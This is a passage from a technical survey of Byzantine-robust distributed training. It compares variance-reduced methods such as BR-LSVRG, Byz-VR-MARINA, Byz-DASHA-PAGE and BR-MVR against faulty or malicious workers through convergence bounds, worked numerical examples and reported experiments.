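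This floor does not reflect any benefit from variance reduction. The proof allows w to be anywhere and bounds the mean squared distance between two honest messages by 8σ²/b, whereas the bound for plain stochastic gradients is 2σ²/b. The same calculation for plain gradients therefore gives a floor a quarter as large, plus a noise term that smaller steps can remove. So the first theorem shows that BR-LSVRG converges quickly to a neighbourhood of the solution, but not that attackers harm it less than they harm plain gradients.

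The second theorem does use the fact that the noise shrinks as x and w approach the solution. It drops the assumption on σ² and has no floor at all:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t-x^*\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)^t\,\Psi_0 \quad\text{if}\quad \gamma \le \min\Big\{\frac{1}{144L},\,\frac p\mu\Big\} \text{ and } b \ge \max\Big\{1,\,\frac{c\delta}{\gamma\mu}\Big\}.$$

Ψ₀ gives the reference points more weight here. The condition on b follows from the earlier inequality. The squared aggregation error is proportional to cδ/b, and the proof multiplies it by γ/μ. If b is at least cδ/(γμ), the product is at most of order γ², which is small enough for the usual proof to work.

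Such a batch can be very large. With γ = 1/(144L), L/μ = 100 and cδ = 0.2,

$$b \ge 0.2 \times 144 \times 100 = 2{,}880 .$$

Many workers hold fewer examples than that. Each drawn example also requires two gradients, so a round takes at least 5,760 gradients, and a worker with a smaller dataset would do better to compute its exact full gradient every round. With centered clipping's c = 4000 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is 5.76 million.

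When the theorem does apply, the guarantee is much better than Byrd-SAGA's. Constants and a logarithmic factor aside, BR-LSVRG needs L/μ + m/b rounds. The bound that Fedin and Gorbunov use for Byrd-SAGA is

$$\frac{m^2L^2}{b^2(1-2\delta)\mu^2} .$$

For m = 10,000, b = 2,880, L/μ = 100 and δ = 0.2, these come to about 103 and 200,000. Without attackers, the minimum batch size is 1 and the theorem gives the known rate of ordinary L-SVRG. Fedin and Gorbunov also find that their bound is no worse than the one for the recursive method of Gorbunov and colleagues, although that method needs neither strong convexity nor a minimum batch size.

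The floor in the first theorem looks avoidable without a larger batch if the step size is much smaller, although Fedin and Gorbunov believe that BR-LSVRG cannot avoid it in the worst case. They may be right for the step sizes they consider. Their proof tracks the distance between the reference points and x*, which does not depend directly on γ. The noise, however, depends on the distance between x and the reference points, which small steps keep small. Wu and colleagues tracked the corresponding distance in their proof for Byrd-SAGA. The same approach for BR-LSVRG gives linear convergence to the exact solution with any batch size, if γ is at most of order pμ/L². With b = 1, p = 1/m, m = 1,000 and L/μ = 100, the error then takes on the order of 10 million rounds to shrink by a factor of e, so an operator would probably still prefer larger batches.

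### Small batches in practice

Fedin and Gorbunov tested the method on regularised logistic regression with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine. They used four standard datasets (a9a, phishing, w8a and mushrooms) with 8,124 to 49,749 examples each. The attackers sent the negative of their honest message, trained on flipped labels, hid a shift in the noise as Baruch and colleagues proposed (with z = 1.06), or sent −0.1 times the honest average.

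With γ = 1/(12L) and batches of 1% of the dataset (81 to 497 examples), BR-LSVRG reached very high accuracy in all runs. Even with b = 1, the gap f(x) − f* always fell to 10⁻⁵ or lower. These batches are far smaller than the second theorem requires. The regularisation made L/μ roughly 1,000, so with c = 1 and δ = 3/16 the minimum batch size is about 27,000, which is more than the number of examples in either the phishing or the mushrooms dataset.

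In a second experiment they compared BR-LSVRG with Byrd-SAGA and Gorbunov and colleagues' recursive method, using batches of 1% and γ = 5/(2L), which is 30 times the largest step size in the first theorem. BR-LSVRG came closer to the minimum than Byrd-SAGA on every dataset and under every attack, and did about as well as the recursive method. Smaller steps did not improve Byrd-SAGA's final accuracy. This is surprising, because Wu and colleagues saw its error keep falling towards zero when all workers shared the same data, though they used mostly different attacks. BR-LSVRG and Byrd-SAGA also use different aggregators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SVRG.

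All of these problems are strongly convex, and the workers share one dataset, so the experiments provide little evidence about neural networks or about workers with different data.

Peng and colleagues avoided the need for a minimum batch size in networks without a server. Their BRAVO-LSVRG replaces the SAGA estimate in BRAVO-SAGA with L-SVRG, using p = 1/m, and one theorem covers both methods with the same step-size limit. In both, each worker applies its own gradient estimate without putting it through a robust aggregator, so the estimate stays unbiased. The sign function limits the attackers' influence at any noise level.

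### Filtering batch gradients

*Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues, 2019) presents a Byzantine-robust version of SVRG for non-convex losses and streaming data. Fedin and Gorbunov overlooked it when they wrote that no Byzantine-robust version of SVRG existed before theirs. In the 2019 method, unlike theirs, the workers compute only the large batch gradients at the reference point, and the server takes the small corrected steps using its own data.

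Training proceeds in epochs. The server sends the current parameters to the workers as the new reference point w, and each honest worker returns the average gradient over b new examples. The server filters these messages and averages the remaining ones into a vector h. It then takes a random number of steps, b on average, each time drawing one example ξ and moving x against

$$\nabla f(x;\xi) - \nabla f(w;\xi) + h .$$

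Attackers can interfere only once per epoch, through h. But an error in h affects every step until the epoch ends, so the filter has to be accurate.

The filter relies on a strong assumption: every single-example gradient, and not only the average one, lies within a distance V of the true gradient. Let q be a small probability of failure that the operator chooses, and let

$$r = 2V\sqrt{\frac{C}{b}}, \qquad C = 2\log\frac{2n}{q} .$$

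The server

1. finds a message that has more than half of all n messages within distance r,
2. keeps every message within 2r of it,
3. repeats both steps with r = 2V if fewer than (1 − δ)n messages remain, and
4. averages the messages it has kept.

With probability at least 1 − q, all honest batch gradients lie within r/2 of the true gradient. The message found in step 1 then has at least one honest message within r, so it is within 1.5r of the true gradient even if an attacker sent it. Every honest message is within 2r of the step 1 message and survives. An attacker's message can survive only if it is within 3.5r of the true gradient. The fallback in step 3 uses distances so large that no honest message can ever fail the test.

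At most δn attackers can each shift the average by a distance proportional to r/n, so the squared error they cause is of order δ²V²/b, up to the factor C. This is smaller than the δρ² of the general lower bound because honest messages cannot lie far from the rest. The theorem uses a step size of 1/(3Lb^(2/3)) and, after T epochs, bounds the expected squared gradient norm by

$$\frac{12\,LF_0}{T\,b^{1/3}} + \frac{32\,V^2}{(1-\delta)^2\,n\,b} + \frac{2176\,\delta^2V^2C}{(1-\delta)^2\,b} .$$

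To reduce this to a target ε, b must be of order 1/(εn) for the second term and δ²/ε for the third. The constants make the third term dominate almost as soon as there is an attacker. With 50 workers, V² = 100 and the largest q the theorem allows, the following batch sizes reduce the larger of these two terms to 4.

| Attackers among 50 workers | Batch size per worker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | about 840 |
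| 10 | about 160,000 |
| 20 | about 1.2 million |

As with the other bounds, only the trend of this one is informative. SVRG does not lower the required batch size because it reduces the noise in the server's own steps. The attackers hide in the noise of ordinary batch gradients, which only a larger b can shrink. In BR-LSVRG, by contrast, the correction reduces the noise in the workers' messages.

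The number of epochs is of order 1/(εb^(1/3)), and each node computes about b gradients per epoch, so its total is of order b^(2/3)/ε. Substituting the two batch sizes gives, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}n^{2/3}} + \frac{\delta^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}} \quad\text{per node,}\qquad \frac{n^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}} + \frac{n\,\delta^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}} \quad\text{for the whole network.}$$

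A server training alone on its own data would need about 1/ε^(5/3) gradients. Ignoring constants, with 50 workers each node computes 7% of that number if there are no attackers and 19% if ten of the 50 are attackers. In the second case, the network computes nine to ten times as many gradients in total as the lone server would. For a fixed fraction δ of attackers, adding workers cannot reduce the work per node below δ^(4/3) of the lone server's, which is 12% here. The method also requires a server with access to the same data distribution as the workers, which rules out most federated learning.

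## SARAH and PAGE: updating the estimate from gradient differences

SVRG's noise grows as the model moves away from the reference point. A worker can keep that distance short by using the previous round's parameters as the reference point. It has no full gradient there, so it takes its gradient estimate from the previous round and adds the change in the gradient since then, measured on a few examples. SARAH, which Lam Nguyen and colleagues published in 2017, works this way. Errors add up over successive estimates, so the worker occasionally computes a full gradient and restarts from it. In PAGE, which Zhize Li and colleagues published in 2021, the restarts happen at random.

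Gorbunov and colleagues combined this estimator with a robust aggregator and called the result Byz-VR-MARINA, after MARINA, an earlier method for compressing messages. The description below leaves out compression, which a later section covers.

### One round of Byz-VR-MARINA

Let ĝ_t be the server's estimate of the gradient at the current parameters x_t. In every round,

1. the server tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability p, and sends the result and ĝ_t to all workers,
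2. each worker computes the new parameters, x_{t+1} = x_t − γĝ_t,
3. on heads, each honest worker sends its full local gradient at x_{t+1},
4. on tails, each honest worker draws b examples, computes their gradients at both x_{t+1} and x_t, and sends the average difference, to which the server adds ĝ_t, and
5. the server aggregates the n resulting vectors into ĝ_{t+1}.

On tails, the vector for worker i is therefore

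$$v_i = \hat g_t + \frac1b\sum_{j\in S_i}\big(\nabla f_{i,j}(x_{t+1})-\nabla f_{i,j}(x_t)\big).$$

All workers share one coin, whereas in BR-LSVRG each worker tosses its own. When the workers hold identical data and the coin lands heads, all honest workers send the same vector, so a (δ, c)-robust aggregator returns the exact gradient and all earlier errors disappear. With p = b/m, each worker computes just under 3b gradients per round on average, about the same as with L-SVRG.

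The worker from the earlier examples, whose three gradients are x − 6, 2x and 3x − 6, shows how this differs from SAGA and SVRG. Suppose the server has the exact gradient, 4, at x = 4, and the model moves to x = 3. The three gradients change by −1, −2 and −3. Adding these changes to 4 gives the possible messages 3, 2 and 1, the same as with the other two methods. If the worker draws the third example and the server adopts its message, 1, the model moves to x = 2.75. The possible messages are now 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.54 for SAGA and 1.04 for SVRG at the same point.

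However, these messages average 0.5, while the full gradient at x = 2.75 is 1.5. The server's previous estimate was too low by 1, and the new messages contain that error. Their mean squared distance from the full gradient is 1.04, no better than SVRG's. But all honest workers start from the same ĝ_t, so their messages contain the same error. It doesn't increase the distance between those messages, which is all that attackers can exploit.

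### How far apart honest messages are

Let ℓ² measure how much the change in the gradient varies from one example to another. For a batch of b examples, the estimated change between two points x and y then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1b\sum_{j\in S_i}\big(\nabla f_{i,j}(x)-\nabla f_{i,j}(y)\big)-\big(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_i(y)\big)\Big\|^2\le\frac{\ell^2}{b}\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

Two honest workers with identical data estimate the same change from independent draws. When they compare messages, ĝ_t cancels and the two variances add, so on tails

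$$\rho^2\le\frac{2\ell^2}{b}\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 .$$

(The corresponding lemma by Gorbunov and colleagues has a 4 in place of the 2 because it does not use the independence of the draws.) For plain stochastic gradients the bound was 2σ²/b, which stays the same however close the model is to the solution. Here the bound shrinks with the model's last movement, which is γ times the length of ĝ_t, so as the gradient shrinks, the room for attackers shrinks in proportion. The required batch size therefore need not grow as training converges, whereas it did with plain stochastic gradients.

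The value of ℓ can be small even when single-example gradients are very noisy. For the loss ½(x − a)², each example's gradient is x − a, so all gradients change by the same amount when x moves. This makes ℓ zero, and honest workers with identical data always send identical messages. In the three-example problem, the gradients change by 1, 2 and 3 per unit of movement, so ℓ² is 2/3.

A worker can reduce ℓ further by drawing examples with steep gradients more often and scaling down their contributions to compensate. If it draws the three examples with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and multiplies the changes by 2, 1 and 2/3, it gets a change of 2 per unit whichever example it draws. These numbers are unusually favourable, but uniform draws can make ℓ² up to m times larger than such weighted draws. Gorbunov and colleagues say their analysis of a Byzantine-robust method is the first to allow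 non-uniform draws.

### Biased estimates and biased aggregation

Robust aggregators are biased, which caused trouble for SAGA and SVRG because their proofs rely on errors that cancel on average. The recursive estimator's errors don't cancel even without attackers, as the inherited error in the example shows. Its proof therefore never relied on cancellation. It starts from an inequality that holds for any estimate ĝ_t and any L-smooth loss:

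$$\begin{aligned} f(x_{t+1})\le{}& f(x_t)-\frac\gamma2\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2+\frac\gamma2\|\hat g_t-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\\ &-\Big(\frac1{2\gamma}-\frac L2\Big)\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The error of ĝ_t appears only through its squared length, so its direction and average don't matter. The last term is negative for small steps. The proof uses it to offset the error, which is limited by how far the model has recently moved.

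How large the error can become depends on the time between full gradients, which is m/b rounds on average. Suppose the model moves a distance d in each of those rounds. In every round the attackers can add an aggregation error with a squared length of up to 2cδℓ²d²/b. If they always push in the same direction, the lengths add up, so the squared total grows with the square of the number of rounds. Honest sampling errors are independent between rounds, so only their squares add up. The two contributions are of order

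$$\Big(\frac mb\Big)^2\cdot\frac{c\,\delta\,\ell^2d^2}{b}=\frac{c\,\delta\,m^2}{b^3}\,\ell^2d^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac mb\cdot\frac{\ell^2d^2}{bn}=\frac{m}{b^2n}\,\ell^2d^2 .$$

If A·d² bounds the sum, the sum adds at most γAd²/2 to the loss, while the negative term is close to −d²/(2γ). The negative term outweighs the sum if γ²A is below 1, so the operator can always offset the attackers' error by choosing a small enough step. In Fedin and Gorbunov's proof for BR-LSVRG, smaller steps did not have this effect.

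Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can reach arbitrary accuracy if its output stays the same when honest workers swap their stochastic gradients in any round, and they added momentum so that each worker's history would matter. Byz-VR-MARINA reaches arbitrary accuracy even though workers with identical data can swap their computed differences without changing the output. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes noise that never fades. With gradient differences the noise goes to zero, so attackers eventually can't disguise their shifts as noise, even if they coordinate them over many rounds.

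### The guarantee

For workers with identical data, the theorem allows any step size up to 1/(L + √A), where

$$A=\frac{6(1-p)}{p}\left(\frac{4c\delta}{p}+\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)n}\right)\frac{\ell^2}{b} .$$

If x̂ is a point picked at random from the first T parameter vectors, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2\le\frac{2F_0}{\gamma T} .$$

The bound has no error floor and does not contain σ². If the workers' data differ, A gains another term and the bound has a floor of 24cδζ²/p. As with BR-LSVRG, the aggregator must work without knowing ρ², which changes throughout training. Under the PŁ condition and with slightly smaller steps, f(x) − f* shrinks by a factor of 1 − γμ per round, apart from a term for the initial error in ĝ.

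To bring the expected squared gradient norm down to ε², Byz-VR-MARINA with p = b/m needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{c\delta m^2}{b^3}+\frac{m}{b^2n}}\right)$$

rounds, leaving out constants, L, ℓ and F₀. Suppose 20 workers hold the same 1,000 examples, with b = 32 and cδ = 0.2. The terms under the root are 6.10 and 0.05, so the factor in brackets is about 3.5. Without attackers only the second term remains, and the factor is about 1.2. The attackers therefore almost triple the number of rounds, but they don't prevent training from reaching any accuracy the operator chooses. Without attackers, the result matches the best possible rate for this class of problems.

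Attackers also change which batch size is cheapest. Multiplying the number of rounds by b shows that each worker computes gradients in proportion to

$$b+\sqrt{\frac{c\delta m^2}{b}+\frac mn} .$$

Without attackers, this is smallest at b = 1, where it is about 8. With cδ = 0.2, it is 448 at b = 1 and smallest at b = 37, where it is 111. So even with gradient differences, attackers make larger batches worthwhile and can raise the total computation about fourteenfold.

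Gorbunov and colleagues give the corresponding bound for sending momentum, as Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2(c\delta+1/n)}{b\,\varepsilon^4} .$$

With σ² = 100 and the other values unchanged, momentum takes fewer rounds than Byz-VR-MARINA when the target ε² is above about 0.3. For ε² = 0.04, momentum takes 513 rounds and Byz-VR-MARINA takes 87. Each Byz-VR-MARINA round uses up to three times as many gradients, so the reduction in computation is closer to a factor of two. This reduction grows as the target shrinks, because the bound for momentum contains 1/ε⁴.

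Byrd-SAGA's guarantee is much weaker. For a condition number L/μ of 100 and δ = 0.2, its bound is about 16 million rounds to shrink the error by a constant factor. Even under the weaker PŁ condition, the bound for Byz-VR-MARINA is

$$\frac{L}{\mu}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{c\delta m^2}{b^3}+\frac{m}{b^2n}}\right)+\frac mb ,$$

or about 380 rounds. If the improvement to Wu and colleagues' proof described earlier also works for batches, it removes one factor of m/b, about 31, from Byrd-SAGA's bound. A gap of more than a thousandfold would remain.

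### Experiments with logistic regression

In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on the whole a9a dataset with four honest workers and one attacker. The server combined messages using plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. Before applying either median, it averaged the messages in pairs. The attacker used the four attacks from the BR-LSVRG experiments: flipped labels, reversed signs, a shift hidden in the noise, and inner-product manipulation. All methods used batches of 32. For each method, they tried step sizes of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

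With Byz-VR-MARINA, the gap f(x) − f* shrank by a constant factor per round, as the theorem predicts. Neither plain stochastic gradients nor momentum converged that fast. Results were similar on w8a, another standard dataset.

The results were more mixed when 15 honest workers each held a different part of a9a and faced five attackers. Byz-VR-MARINA and momentum both beat plain stochastic gradients. Byz-VR-MARINA did best without attackers, against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, and against inner-product manipulation, while momentum did best against flipped labels and reversed signs. These two attacks don't depend on hiding in the noise, which may explain why removing more noise did not help. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest choosing between the two methods automatically, but leave this for future work.

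They also tested the SVRG counterpart of Byrd-SAGA as a stand-in for it. With a non-convex regulariser and all workers holding the full dataset, Byz-VR-MARINA converged to the exact solution, but the SVRG method did not. The estimator may not fully explain this difference, since BR-LSVRG later performed about as well as Byz-VR-MARINA, though on convex problems.

### Letting each worker keep its own estimate

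In Byz-VR-MARINA every honest worker builds on ĝ_t, which attackers have already influenced. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, changed this. In their methods, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and Byz-DASHA-PAGE, each worker adds the measured change to its own previous estimate instead:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\frac1b\sum_{j\in S_i}\big(\nabla f_{i,j}(x_{t+1})-\nabla f_{i,j}(x_t)\big).$$

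A shared coin flip still determines when the workers replace their estimates with full gradients. The server aggregates the vᵢ and uses the result to update the model, but the workers' estimates never include that result. If the workers start from full gradients, the two methods differ only in how they handle compressed messages.

The change has a cost. Honest workers no longer share one starting point, so their sampling errors separate them more with every round until the next full gradient. After m/b rounds with movements of length d, the squared distance between two honest messages is of order

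$$\frac mb\cdot\frac{\ell^2d^2}{b}=\frac{m}{b^2}\,\ell^2d^2 ,$$

which is m/b times as large as in Byz-VR-MARINA. This gives attackers more room in any single round. But their errors no longer accumulate, because the next round's messages don't contain them. The squared aggregation error is of order cδm/b² times ℓ²d², whereas the accumulated error in Byz-VR-MARINA was of order cδm²/b³. The new method comes out ahead by a factor of m/b. Reducing the distance between honest messages is therefore not always the best choice if it means building on a value that attackers have influenced.

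The guarantee by Rammal and colleagues reflects this. Without compression, and again leaving out constants, the number of rounds is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt m}{b}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{(1-\delta)n}}+\sqrt{c\delta}\right)\right).$$

The next table compares the factors that multiply 1/ε² for m = 1,000, b = 32 and n = 20. The cases with attackers use c = 1 and δ = 0.2. The last column uses the largest step size each theorem allows and assumes ℓ = L.

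| Method | Constants omitted | Constants included |
|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA, no attackers | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, four attackers | 3.5 | 12.9 |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE, four attackers | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The last column omits a factor of 2LF₀, which is the same for all three rows. It gives the fairer comparison because the constants in the two theorems multiply the attackers' terms differently. When workers hold different data, the new methods also have a lower error floor.

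In experiments on the phishing dataset, Rammal and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a non-convex regulariser on 16 workers, three of them Byzantine. The server used the coordinate-wise median after grouping, and the attacks were the same four as in the a9a experiments. With identical data on all workers, both new methods converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA and reached a lower error under every attack. Byz-DASHA-PAGE did best, presumably because of how it handles compression.

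The same ranking held when the workers had different data, and training fluctuated less with the new methods than with Byz-VR-MARINA. The improvement was clearest for flipped labels and reversed signs, the attacks under which momentum had beaten Byz-VR-MARINA. However, the main comparison did not include momentum, so it doesn't show whether the new methods match momentum under those attacks.

### Sampling workers and clipping the differences

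Large systems rarely use all their workers in every round. A phone may be offline or low on battery, and a server with millions of clients doesn't need to wait for all of them. But if the server samples a few workers at random, most of the sample may be attackers, even when they are a small minority overall. With five attackers among 20 workers and samples of four, attackers hold at least three of the four places in about one round in 31. With 100 attackers among 1,000 workers and samples of ten, they hold a majority in about one round in 7,700, but one such round is enough for them to change the model however they like.

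No aggregator can prevent this, because every robust rule assumes an honest majority. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit the damage instead. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, samples C workers on tails and shortens every gradient difference that is longer than

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\alpha\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| .$$

The server then aggregates the shortened differences and adds the result to ĝ_t. Centered clipping also shortens deviations from an earlier result, usually to a fixed maximum length τ, whereas here the maximum length shrinks as the model's updates get smaller.

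If each example's loss is L-smooth, no honest difference can be longer than L‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖, so with α = L and no compression, this limit leaves every honest message unchanged. In the three-example problem, L is 3, and when x moves from 4 to 3, the honest differences are −1, −2 and −3. If attackers fill the whole sample and all send 1,000, the server clips each value to 3. The estimate becomes 7 when it should be 2, which is a serious error, but the next full gradient removes it. Plain stochastic gradients have no such limit, because an honest gradient can be long even when the model has barely moved.

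On heads, when the workers send full gradients, the server doesn't clip, so it must sample enough workers to ensure an honest majority. With five attackers and an aggregator that tolerates 40%, it needs at least 13 workers to keep the attackers' share below 40% even if all five are sampled. Data and Diggavi had earlier required a sample at least three times the number of attackers in every round. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP needs a large sample only on heads, and its guarantee holds even if the server samples a single worker on tails.

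Sampling workers requires a smaller step size. The error from a round with too many attackers stays in the estimate until the next full gradient, and several such errors can point in the same direction, so A gains a term proportional to the probability of such a round divided by p². If the samples are large enough to rule out such rounds, this term vanishes. For typical parameter values, the bound then matches Byz-VR-MARINA's, even though only C workers compute gradients in most rounds.

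Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a9a with 15 honest workers and five attackers, all with the full dataset, sampling four workers per round. They designed an attack called shift-back for this setting. The attackers follow the protocol until they hold a majority of the sample, and then all send x₀ − x_t, the vector from the current parameters to the starting point. Without clipping, the model stayed near its starting point. With clipping, it converged linearly to the exact solution and needed fewer passes over the data than training with all 20 workers in every round. Other clipping lengths slowed training but did not prevent convergence.

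Clipping can also extend to other methods. The server clips each worker's deviation from the previous aggregate to a multiple of the model's last movement, aggregates the clipped deviations, and adds the result to the previous aggregate. Malinovsky and colleagues tried this with momentum on MNIST, because standard variance reduction works poorly on neural networks. They gave 20 workers different data and made five of them Byzantine. Without clipping, no aggregator withstood the shift-back attack. Under the other attacks, training with clipping did at least as well as training without it. They don't prove that this extension converges, and honest workers' momentum vectors can exceed the clipping limit, while their gradient differences cannot.

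The method also forms a chapter of the 2026 thesis by Malinovskii, who spells his name Malinovsky in the paper. The thesis adds a simplified version, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP+, and an analysis without full gradients. Every method so far in this section occasionally computes full gradients.

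## Variance-reduced momentum for streaming data

Computing a full local gradient removes the errors that accumulate in a recursive estimate, but a worker can't do this while new examples keep arriving. It can instead shrink old errors a little each round, as momentum does, while still using SARAH's gradient differences. *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD* (Cutkosky and Orabona, 2019) proposed such an estimator, STORM (stochastic recursive momentum), for training without attackers. STORM needs neither a table of stored gradients nor a full gradient.

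### One step of STORM

Let g(x, ξ) be the gradient at x on the examples ξ that a worker has just drawn, and let η = 1 − β be the weight that momentum gives to the newest gradient. (The η in Krum's variance condition was a different quantity.) In this notation, ordinary momentum replaces u with (1 − η)u + η g(x_new, ξ). STORM's update is

$$v \leftarrow g(x_{\text{new}},\xi) + (1-\eta)\big(v - g(x_{\text{old}},\xi)\big).$$

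The STORM update equals ordinary momentum plus (1 − η) times the difference g(x_new, ξ) − g(x_old, ξ). It reduces to SARAH without restarts when η = 0 and to a plain stochastic gradient when η = 1.

Ordinary momentum lags because it averages gradients from earlier points. The extra difference corrects the old estimate for the model's move to the new point before the worker averages it with the new gradient. Both gradients in the difference must come from the same examples. For the loss ½(x − a)², their sampling noise then cancels exactly. If they came from different examples, the difference would contain the full sampling noise of both, even if the model had hardly moved.

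Suppose the three gradients from the earlier sections, x − 6, 2x and 3x − 6, now come from three equally common kinds of example in a stream. A worker's estimate is exactly right at x = 4, where the average gradient is 4, and the model then moves to x = 3, where the average is 2. With η = 0.1, the possible results are as follows.

| Example drawn | Momentum | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| x − 6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
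| 2x | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 3x − 6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.0 |

STORM's results are centred on the right value but are more scattered than ordinary momentum's, with a variance of 0.32 instead of 0.14. Attackers exploit scatter rather than lag, because honest workers with identical data all lag by about the same amount. STORM therefore helps against attackers indirectly, by removing the lag that limits how many rounds ordinary momentum can average over. Workers can then average over many more rounds.

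### How the noise settles

Let e be the difference between a worker's estimate and its true gradient. In every round,

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,e_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{noise in the gradient}) + (1-\eta)\,(\text{noise in the difference}).$$

If the model moves a distance d per round and workers hold identical data, the squared distance between two honest messages settles at no more than

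$$\rho^2 \le \frac4b\left(\eta\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\ell^2d^2}{\eta}\right),$$

where ℓ again measures how much the change in the gradient varies between examples. A small η suppresses the gradient noise but lets the noise in the differences build up. With σ² = 100, b = 1, ℓ = 1 and d = 0.01, the bound is about 4 at η = 0.01, compared with 200 for plain stochastic gradients. The best choice is η = ℓd/σ = 0.001, which lowers it to 0.8.

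At the best η, the bound is 8σℓd/b, which is proportional to d, so the noise can go to zero as the steps get shorter, even with a batch size of 1. Cutkosky and Orabona shrink the step size roughly as t^(−1/3) over the rounds t, and η as t^(−2/3). They set both from the gradients seen so far, so the operator doesn't need to know σ. Earlier methods with the same convergence rate had to pause for "mega-batches", typically of at least T^(2/3) examples in a run of T rounds, or 10,000 examples for a million rounds.

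Cutkosky and Orabona point out that the estimate is biased, because its past errors influenced the model's current parameters. Like the proof for SARAH, theirs bounds the squared length of the error without relying on errors cancelling, which makes the method well suited to use with a robust aggregator.

### Why each example's loss must be smooth

The noise in the differences is small only if the gradient on a single example changes little when the model does. Cutkosky and Orabona assume that every example's loss is L-smooth. Karimireddy and colleagues use a weaker version that has to hold only on average over the examples:

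$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x,\xi)-g(y,\xi)\|^2 \le L^2\|x-y\|^2 .$$

The assumption requires the mean squared change in the gradient on one example to shrink at least as fast as the square of the distance x moves. Smoothness of the average loss does not guarantee this. Suppose the loss on an example with value a is |x − a|, and the values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gradient of the average loss is 2x − 1, which changes gradually, but the gradient on one example is either −1 or +1 and jumps by 2 when x passes a. If x moves by 0.01, the gradient jumps on one example in a hundred, so the mean squared change is 0.04. If x moves by only 0.001, the mean squared change is 0.004, which is smaller by a factor of ten, whereas the assumption requires a factor of a hundred.

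Under this assumption, the minimum number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared gradient norm down to ε² falls from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³, which STORM achieves. In *Momentum-based variance-reduced proximal stochastic gradient method for composite nonconvex stochastic optimization*, Xu and Xu (2020) obtained the same order for losses with an added non-smooth term, using as few as one example per update.

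### Adding a robust aggregator

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues combined the estimator, which they call momentum-based variance reduction (MVR), with a (δ, c)-robust aggregator. BR-MVR here refers to the Byzantine-robust form. Each honest worker sends its own estimate v. As in Byz-DASHA-PAGE, this estimate never includes the server's aggregate, so attackers can affect it only by changing the model's parameters.

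For workers with identical data, and leaving out constants, L and the initial gap F₀, the numbers of rounds are

$$\frac{\sigma^2(c\delta+1/n)}{b\,\varepsilon^4}\ \text{ for momentum}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma\sqrt{c\delta+1/n}}{\sqrt b\,\varepsilon^3}\ \text{ for BR-MVR.}$$

Suppose σ = 1, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, with 20 workers and cδ = 0.2, so that cδ + 1/n = 0.25. Momentum then takes 2,500 rounds and BR-MVR takes 500. BR-MVR computes two gradients per example, so it reduces total computation by a factor of 2.5. The advantage grows as the target gets stricter and shrinks with larger batches. At b = 25 both formulas give 100 rounds, so BR-MVR doubles the computation without reducing the number of rounds.

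With the constants included and L = F₀ = 1, the momentum theorem requires about 6.8 million rounds and the BR-MVR theorem about 720,000. These figures are far too pessimistic for planning, but the settings behind them show why BR-MVR needs fewer rounds. To keep the lag small, the momentum theorem sets η = 8Lγ. BR-MVR can use η = 192(1 + cδ)L²γ², which is much smaller when γ is small. In this example, BR-MVR takes steps about nine times as long as momentum does and still averages over nearly three times as many rounds, roughly 2,100 instead of 770.

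The proof uses a batch of T examples per worker in the first round, 720,000 here, so that the estimates start out accurate. Karimireddy and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that changing γ and η over time, as Cutkosky and Orabona do, removes the need for such a large batch. Even with γ and η fixed, a first batch of 1/η examples, about 2,100, gives the same bound. Karimireddy and colleagues ran experiments only on ordinary momentum, so their case for BR-MVR is purely theoretical.

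### Averaging the models as well as the gradients

The momentum theorem sets γ and η from σ, δ and c, which an operator rarely knows. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, avoid this dependence with a method that Levy published a year earlier for training without attackers. Its step size depends only on the smoothness constant L. They call it double momentum because it averages both the gradients and the points at which workers compute them.

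The server updates a vector w, but it sends the workers x, a weighted average of all the values w has taken so far. The value from round k gets a weight proportional to k. The server also keeps w inside a region of diameter D, so x moves by at most 2D/(t + 1) in round t, however badly the attackers have distorted the update.

Each worker computes its STORM estimate at x with η = 1/t. Multiplying the error formula by t gives

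$$t\,e_t = (t-1)\,e_{t-1} + (\text{noise in the gradient}) + (t-1)\,(\text{noise in the difference}).$$

The factor t − 1 in the last term would be a problem if x moved by a constant distance, but the movement shrinks at the same rate as the factor grows. Every round therefore adds a new error of bounded size to t·e. These errors are zero on average given the past, so their mean squares add up. For b = 1 the result is

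$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_t\|^2 \le \frac{2\sigma^2+8\ell^2D^2}{t}.$$

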